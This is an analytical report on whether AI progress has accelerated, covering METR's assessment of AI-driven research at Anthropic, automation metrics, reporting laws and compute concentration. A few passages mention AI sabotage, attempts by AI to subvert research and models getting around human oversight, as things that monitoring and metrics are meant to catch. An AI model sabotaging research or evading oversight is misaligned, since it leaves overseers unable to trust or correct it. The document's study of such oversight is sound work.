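On real data, the same method found a break in April 2024, after which capabilities rose 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the estimated acceleration fell to about 1.7-fold and its date moved to mid-2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90% for the ECI in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration for METR's time horizons in October.

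Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more strictly. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This method penalises curves that fit past data closely but predict later data badly.

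Three measures had clearly accelerated: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on these measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate.

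The fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning problems of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained for. Its data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

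The choice of models still affects estimates of a change of pace, as a newer case shows. In November 2026, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7×, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

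Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4×, according to Globaia. In METR's view, 1.4× is closer to the truth for the field if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and some of its speed came from catching up, but too low if competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. METR also cautions that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

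### Compute or better algorithms

The date of a break is weak evidence of its cause. Reasoning models appeared within a few months of developers expanding reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation to answer each question, so Epoch AI's curves can't be used to separate the effects of these changes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, but METR had access to the company's internal data. Outsiders could not have ruled out this cause, since they lack compute figures for most of the recent closed models.

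Even without a break, it is hard to tell how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues used this relationship:

capability = k ln(training compute) + b

A higher b means better algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training method and differ mainly in compute. They then used k to work out how fast b had risen among leading models. On average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

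The result is very sensitive to k. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew 5× a year, the remainder must come from algorithms:

| Value of k | Family with about this value | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Llama 2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | about 3× a year |
| 0.168 | Average of three families | 0.27 | 0.28 | about 5× a year |
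| 0.12 | Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.36 | about 20× a year |

All three rows fit the same overall progress. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50× a year for their main method, and their central estimates from other statistical models ran from 2.7× to 20×. Adding more leading AI models to the data would not do much to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, because the two have improved together for years. That requires models that combine old algorithms with a lot of compute, or new algorithms with little, and developers have few reasons to train large models with old algorithms.

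Direct comparisons of individual models are even less stable. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The difference in compute came from the two developers' different choices, but treating it as a monthly trend would imply a 240-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency in a year.

The division into compute and algorithms may also be misleading, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments, rather than researchers' time, limit algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. As a check, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that horizons rose with compute at similar rates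 in both, levelling off somewhat for the largest models. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year.

Under their assumption, and with the slower growth in compute that OpenAI was projecting, Whitfill and colleagues expect a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. But they exclude the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to speed up algorithmic progress without extra compute. METR believes that AI's help with research caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, a forecast based on compute alone would underestimate the pace of progress.

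## What only the companies know about unreleased models and internal research

METR needed internal data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Chip sales, satellite images and benchmark scores provide almost no information about a company's unreleased models or how much of its research its AI systems now do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks measure what models can do but not how much those models speed up the development of new ones.

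### Models that outsiders can't yet test

METR's study of Anthropic covered three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reported that their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. All three were still unreleased when METR published the study on 5 November, at least three months after Model 2 finished training. The study also included a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

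Companies rarely publish the date when a model finished training, so outsiders can't estimate the typical delay before release, though it has varied. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later.

An analyst can use a trend to convert an assumed release delay into a capability gap. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month lead means time horizons about 1.8 times as long, or 2^(3/3.6), and a seven-month lead means about 3.8 times as long. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises 14 points a year, the same leads equal about 3.5 and 8 points. These figures assume that internal models follow the public trend. They are too low if progress inside the company has sped up, or if the company is holding back a model because it is unusually capable.

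### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its compute bill went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, but they don't show how much of the rest went to the AI agents its own staff use. Spending on those agents would be a useful sign of automated research.

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says the money went to "safety monitoring", which would be a narrower category. Anthropic calls the percentages conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A single week may also be unrepresentative,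 because the start or end of a large training run can change the total considerably.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research

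In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic had its own models rate the work based on Slack messages and other internal records.

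By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The estimate could be too high because the rating models may give AI too much credit, especially if a person corrected the work without writing anything down. Agents also leave far more written records than people who are thinking or talking to each other. The estimate could also be too low, since staff may use Claude without mentioning it, which would make their documents look like unaided work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

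Even if accurate, the 26% figure would not measure how much faster research is going. Suppose it is a share of the hours the work would otherwise take, and that work led by Claude takes no human time. Staff could then do at most 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much work. Doubling the pace would therefore require a large contribution from the work that Claude and staff do together. This fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR, that most of the speed-up comes from AI assistance rather than autonomous work.

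The rise from February to August also covers only about six months of ratings, which can't show whether growth will continue at the same rate once the tasks that are easiest to hand over are gone. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year.

Anthropic's other figures measure activity. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand according to Business Today. At that rate, the system reviewed 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or one every three to six minutes for each of the 30,000 agents. Either most transcripts were very short or the monitor also covered other platforms. In either case, the number of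 agents is a poor measure of how much research they completed.

### Code, surveys and delegated tasks

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the company's figure from June 2026. According to Anthropic's securities filing, the share was over 90% by September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

These numbers overstate the effect on research if much of the extra code has little value. Kwa tried to infer researchers' productivity from Anthropic's code output, using assumptions that other METR staff dispute. The discussion of that analysis includes a limiting case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work once took half of researchers' time, even instant coding can only double the output of both. More generally, if the other work took a share s of the time,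 output can increase by a factor of at most 1/s. A 45-fold increase would require s to be at most 2.2%, which isn't plausible for research. Most of the increase must therefore come from code that engineers would not previously have thought worth writing, or from AI speeding up the other work as well.

The share of code can also understate AI's role, because it does not count help with choosing experiments or interpreting results.

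Staff report a larger speedup from AI than measured progress suggests. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Over roughly the same period, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The 12-fold and twofold figures can both be right if a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back, or if people report their speed on the tasks where AI helps most. But people also find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

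OpenAI's success rates for tasks delegated to internal agents are too high as a measure of all research work if researchers mainly delegate tasks that suit an agent, and too low if unclear instructions or faulty tools cause many of the failures.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, code volumes and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few of their requests.

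METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark trend behind this estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices in the analysis. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help.

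uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, lists the main ways the estimate could be wrong. It is too high if the benchmarks favour tasks that a program can check, or if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It is too low if growth has picked up further in recent months, or if benchmark scores understate the models' practical effects.

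METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't weigh it for themselves. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

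Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the benefit of access most clearly. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used the private data to calculate a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the speedup seem further below the threshold of two than the evidence supported.

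Anthropic's safety policy defines one threshold in terms of compressing two years of past progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review by METR (2026) also found problems that the public could not have seen. Anthropic's February 2026 report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR found that the survey was too small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests of the model.

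METR's independence is also limited. It takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, and one team member discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to its employees', which would make the public less dependent on one group's judgement.

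### Fourteen ways to measure automated research

Better figures require agreement on what to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does, and others track the pace of progress or whether people can still supervise the work. The last column of the table shows how far an outsider could check each metric without access to the company.

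| Metric | What it could reveal | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Potential for automation | Yes, for released models |
| 2. AI alone against people and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Yes, for released models, but expensive |
| 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Ability to supervise AI | No |
| 4. Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Need for supervision | Yes, for released models |
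| 5. Fall in the compute needed for a given score | Pace of progress | Roughly |
| 6. Staff views on productivity | Where AI helps most | No |
| 7. AI's part in major decisions | Reliance on AI | No |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Shift from doing research to directing AI | No |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Whether review is keeping up | No |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Need for supervision | No |
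| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Replacement of staff | Numbers roughly, performance no |
| 12. Compute by type of use | Growth of internal AI use | Roughly, from spending |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Replacement of labour by chips | Partly, from accounts |
| 14. Actions AI may take without approval | Autonomy that the company allows | No |

Chan and colleagues recommend that outsiders start with metrics 11 and 12, using sources such as LinkedIn profiles and reported spending. Neither is easy to interpret. The number of researchers may stay high, or even rise, while AI makes each of them more valuable, and then fall suddenly. Spending data don't show how much compute goes to internal agents, which is the part of metric 12 most relevant to automation.

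Published accounts give an approximate figure for metric 13. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in expenses. The proper calculation would use research spending alone. A higher share could simply mean larger training runs or more expensive chips.

Most of the metrics also record automation after it has happened. If research depends on one task that only people can do, such as setting its direction, the metrics could show almost complete automation even though research has not sped up much. Automating that task might then speed up research greatly while barely changing the metrics. Companies would also collect most of the data, so a company worried about regulation could understate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run surveys to a common standard, and that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially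 to governments.

### What the law requires developers to report

Some reporting is already compulsory. The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act apply above a threshold of training compute, as will New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | What authorities receive | What the public receives | What can stay secret |
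|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; technical documentation on request | List of models above the threshold; summary of training data | Training compute, technical documentation |
| California | 10²⁶ operations | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, trade secrets |
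| New York | 10²⁶ operations | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework | Trade secrets and other sensitive details |

None of these laws requires developers to publish a model's training compute. In California, incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law does not cover them. California's strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

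California's law deals most directly with unreleased models. Chan and colleagues note that it requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The EU Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that such a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that the company never intends to sell.

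Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers count compute from post-training and the generation of synthetic training data as well as from pre-training. They may count operations or calculate the total from chips and time, and their estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. This is much stricter than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" estimates, as it should be, since developers have their own records. Even so, a model with a reported total between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. Pre-training for DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 3% below the threshold, so the rules on post-training probably determine whether the model exceeds it.

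### Capable models below the threshold

A threshold on training compute can miss capable models because developers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that amount falls sixfold a year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP two years later. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is right at California's threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the law's definition covers GPT-5.

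Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide how dangerous a model is. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a threshold spares small developers the cost of a full evaluation.

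The EU Act partly follows this approach. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it should not be designated. Independent tests can inform these decisions for released models, but the Commission would have to rely largely on the developer's own reports for a model that only the developer uses.

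## Detecting concentration of AI compute and capability early

Legal thresholds apply to one model or developer at a time, so they don't show whether a few companies are gaining control of most of the world's AI capacity. This could happen if a few companies owned most of the chips or rented most of them from their owners. It could also happen if one firm designed most of the chips, one developer had models that nobody else could match, or a few developers earned most of the revenue.

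The main worry about concentration is that a company with most of the world's computing capacity could decide who gets to use advanced AI and at what price. If more compute also produces better models, its rivals would struggle to catch up. One advantage of concentration is that governments can regulate a handful of companies more easily than hundreds. Early warning matters because governments have more options before companies build the data centres than afterwards.

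### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top-n share, the combined share of the n largest holders. The Herfindahl index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The effective number of holders is 1 / HHI. Four holders with 25% each have an HHI of 0.25, or four effective holders. If one of them has 70% and the others 10% each, the HHI is 0.52, or 1.9 effective holders. The top-four share is 100% in both cases.

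### The five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers give very different results depending on which total they are compared with. The last two columns of the table use a world total of 16 million H100e in operation.

| Developer | H100e | Share of the five | Squared | Share of the world | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 28% | 0.080 | 10.9% | 0.012 |
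| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 26% | 0.066 | 9.9% | 0.010 |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 19% | 0.037 | 7.4% | 0.006 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 16% | 0.026 | 6.2% | 0.004 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64M | 10% | 0.011 | 4.0% | 0.002 |
| Total | 6.15M | 100% | 0.22 | 38% | 0.03 |

Among the five, the HHI is 0.22, or about 4.5 effective holders. The five have 38% of the world's compute and contribute 0.03 to the world's HHI. The other 62% adds an unknown amount, but at most 0.07 if no other user has more compute than OpenAI. The world's HHI would then be between 0.03 and 0.10, or 10 to 30 effective holders.

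The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.18. The guidelines concern shares of sales, but by that standard the same five companies look highly concentrated when the narrow total is used and not when the wide one is. The wide total is suited to judging who controls AI computing in general. The narrow total is suited to judging who could train the next leading model, provided the list of contenders is complete. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the list covers only American developers so far because Epoch AI knows that industry best.

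The world total is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million assumes that chips start running one quarter after their sale. With no delay, the total is 20 million and the share of the five is 31%. With a delay of two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million and the share rises to about 47%. That share includes an adjustment for DeepMind and Meta, whose estimates start from chip purchases and so also fall with a longer delay. Without the adjustment, the share would be 51%.

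Epoch AI concluded that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. It suggested that smaller language-model companies, services that run open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics used much of the rest.

Uncertainty in the estimates affects the ranking more than it affects the HHI. DeepMind's interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. At the lower end, DeepMind would rank third, barely ahead of Meta, and the HHI among the five would be 0.22. At the upper end, it would be far ahead of OpenAI, but the HHI would be only 0.24. A tracker could therefore be fairly sure how concentrated the group is without knowing who leads it. If the errors are independent, the total for the five has a 90% interval of roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e, or 33% to 47% of 16 million.

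### Concentration in ownership, supply and orders

The same measures are higher for other parts of the industry. Where the sources give only the largest shares, the HHI in the table is a minimum.

| What is counted | Largest shares | HHI | Effective holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of running chips, by developer | Five developers, 38% | 0.03–0.10 | 10–30 |
| Ownership of chips | Five hyperscalers, 71% | at least 0.12 | at most 9 |
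| Chip supply, by designer | Nvidia, over 60% | at least 0.36 | at most 2.8 |
| Signed compute contracts | OpenAI and Anthropic, 89% | about 0.40 | about 2.5 |
| Location of chips, by country | United States, over 70% | at least 0.49 | at most 2 |

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The 71% figure is slightly higher than its earlier estimate of two-thirds. The minimum Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is based on Google owning 25% and the other four hyperscalers splitting the remaining 46% equally.

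The figure for Nvidia comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data. The American share comes from Understanding AI, which notes that this share is still growing. A chip's location does not establish who controls it, because companies also build data centres abroad.

The contract figure needs the most caution. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed deals at face value, including the maximum amounts of "up to" contracts. It lists $730 billion for OpenAI, $672 billion for Anthropic and $71 billion for Microsoft, the third largest. The list seems incomplete, because Anthropic's amended filing gives about $895 billion. That figure would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and raise their joint share to about 91%.

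A more serious problem is that companies that buy their own chips, such as Google, need few compute contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything, so they dominate any list of these contracts, even though they had only about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025.

### From a level to a warning

A high share is a weaker warning than a rapidly rising one. If a group's compute grows by a factor g each year and the world's by a factor w, the time until its share rises from s₀ to a threshold S is:

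t = ln(S / s₀) / ln(g / w)

The five developers' share of the world's compute would rise from 38% to 50% in ln(0.5 / 0.384) / ln(4 / 3.3) = 1.4 years, or by about May 2027, if their compute grew 4× a year and the world's grew 3.3×. The first rate is OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025, and the second is Epoch AI's average since 2022. If the world's compute instead grew 2.6× a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, the rise would take 0.6 years, and the share would already have passed 50% in August 2026.

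The assumption of 4× fits the recent past. Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers add up to 1.46 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.15 million a year later, 4.2 times as much. The world's stock tripled over the same period, so the five developers' share rose from about 27% to 38%.

Newer evidence suggests slower growth in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's spending is only 3×, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so spending may have grown faster than compute. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available by mid-2026, which is an annual pace of about 3×. The table shows how long the five developers would take to reach 50% from the end of 2025:

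| | World grows 2.6× | World grows 3× | World grows 3.3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers grow 3× | 1.8 years | never | never |
| Developers grow 3.5× | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 4.5 years |
| Developers grow 4× | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |

The first column is the best guide to the present, because additions to the world's computing capacity have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in total capacity will also approach 2.5× a year. With the developers' capacity growing 3× to 4× a year, their share in early December 2026 would be between 44% and 57%. They may already hold more than half, but the data are too imprecise to tell.

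The starting share is also uncertain, with an interval of 33–47%. With growth of 4× and 3.3×, the share would take more than two years to reach 50% from the low end of that interval, but about four months from the high end.

Chip production limits how long the developers' compute can grow faster than the world's. If theirs grew 4× a year and the world's grew 2.6×, they would take about 18 million of the 26 million H100-equivalents added in 2026. In 2027 they would need another 74 million, but only 67 million would be added. They could make up the difference by renting chips from other users, but by early 2028 they would need more than the entire world stock.

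Epoch AI argues that leading developers will then have to slow to the pace of chip production unless production speeds up. Sustaining 4× growth would require more than doubling AI capex every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Slower growth in compute would not stop progress, because developers could still train new models with the chips they had.

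SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to account for half of new computing capacity by the end of 2027 and to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He reasons that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as older ones, so the newest additions provide more compute than everything built before.

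The two companies start with less than half of the total, so taking half of the additions can't by itself lift them above half, however efficient the new chips are. The forecast can be right only if their share of new chips keeps rising after 2027, or if "usable" leaves out many older chips. The formula gives a similar date under favourable assumptions. If the two companies start from 18% at the end of 2025 and their compute grows 4× a year while the total grows 2.6×, they reach 50% in the spring of 2028. If OpenAI's compute grows 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×, their combined growth is about 3.4× in the first year, and continuing at that rate would delay the date to late 2029.

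### Signals in order of lead time

Estimates of running chips come too late to give much warning. Epoch AI published its figures for December 2025 on 9 September 2026, the month after the five developers crossed 50% in the fastest case above. Some signals are available earlier, but they are less direct.

| Signal | Lead over running chips | Evidence on its accuracy | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
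|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and construction | About 8 months to 3 years | Mixed record on individual sites | Delayed or redesigned sites | Existing chips that change users |
| Signed contracts | Months to several years | Few cases, some slow to start | Maximum amounts counted as firm | Companies that buy their own chips |
| Spending plans and capex | Up to about a year | Good on total capex until early 2026 | Higher prices, not more chips | Chips financed by separate companies |
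| Chip sales | One or two quarters | Good for Nvidia, weak for Amazon and Huawei | Chips waiting for power | Who will use the chips |
| Running chips | None | Two methods agree closely for OpenAI | Rank changes within the intervals | Developers outside the five |
| Capability gaps | None | Tests on simulated data | Narrow or contaminated benchmarks | Unreleased models |

These tests mostly evaluate forecasts of capacity, spending or capability. They don't show how often a signal would correctly warn of concentration. Measuring that would require comparing the signal with past cases of concentration.

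#### Construction

Epoch AI describes construction as an early and concrete signal of how fast AI development capacity is growing, but the lead time varies. In Epoch AI's data, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 went from no capacity to 280,000 H100e in the eight months from February to October 2025. Meta's Hyperion site had no capacity in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. Forecast dates can slip, as they did at Stargate Abilene.

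An alert triggered whenever a company took the record for the largest single site would go off too often. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the record passed from one site to another seven times, and Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all held it at some point. Even very large sites have only a small share of the world's compute. Hyperion will have about 3% in January 2028 if the world total keeps growing 2.6× a year.

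Construction data also don't show changes in who uses existing chips. When Anthropic rented the first Colossus data centre in May 2026, it gained about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of its total at the end of 2025, with no new construction. Applying this transfer to the end-2025 figures raises the HHI among the five developers from 0.221 to 0.234 but leaves the top-five share and every measure of ownership unchanged.

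#### Contracts, revenue and spending

Contracts show who intends to use future capacity, which is often unclear from construction alone. But they can be slow to take effect, as Meta's contract with CoreWeave was, and some may be canceled. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can still leave some of them if the supplier seriously breaches them. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

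Revenue growth can be an earlier sign of concentration than compute contracts, because revenue pays for them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its large new compute deals followed in April and May. But extrapolating such growth is risky. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) puts the company's quarterly growth at 140% earlier in the year and about 50% in the third quarter. If sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 33 and the second by five.

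Forecasts of total capex have had some success. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that hyperscaler spending was in line with an earlier projection. In May, however, Epoch AI had expected capex to keep growing by about 70% a year and the world's compute by about 3×. Capex in the third quarter was 118% higher than a year earlier, while the stock of compute had grown only 2.6-fold in the year to June. Some of the extra spending may produce chips later, and some may reflect higher prices. An analyst can infer little about concentration from total capex without also knowing who will use the chips.

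### Open-weight and Chinese models

Concentration of capability is easier to express as a time lag than as a share. The lag is the time since the leading models first reached a follower's current score. According to *The Epoch Brief*, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a four-month lag is a gap of nearly five points.

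How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. Epoch AI found that in cybersecurity, the leading open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In CAISI's tests, another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. The general estimate of four months could be too low if developers tune open-weight models to public benchmarks.

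The leading closed models are close in capability. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, a difference of less than two months of progress at the usual pace. OpenAI led in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering, so neither had a general monopoly on capability.

A constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in capability. A four-month lead means time horizons 1.5 times as long if METR's time horizons double every seven months, but 2.2 times as long if they double every 3.6 months. The lag also covers only released models, so a developer with a much better internal model would look closer to its rivals than it is.

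China's lag in compute has been much longer than its lag in capability. Epoch AI analysed data up to January 2025 and found that training compute for leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9× a year since late 2021, against 4.8× elsewhere. At that pace, China would have needed about two years to reach the level others had already reached, which implies a compute gap of about 8×. A different trend line gave growth of 3.5× a year and a lag of 1.5 years. These figures are old and can't be compared exactly with the 2026 capability lags, but they suggest that followers can stay within months of the leaders in capability while using far less compute.

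Revenue is more concentrated than capability. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

### When compute shares mislead

One objection to tracking compute shares is that the company that owns compute is not always the one using it. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but rents some of it to Anthropic, a competitor of its own AI division. Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors jointly own some data centres attributed to a single technology company.

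Counting chips by owner and counting them by user measure different kinds of control. The tenant usually decides which models run on the chips during a contract, and the owner decides who gets them next when it ends. Counting by user is therefore better for predicting who can train a leading model in the next year, while counting by owner is better for judging who could later cut others off. Contract terms determine how soon that could happen.

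*Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* argues that power is moving from AI developers to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, because they can profit whichever model customers choose. It cites a survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens used, up from 23% a year earlier. If so, tracking only the leading developers would miss the companies that are gaining power.

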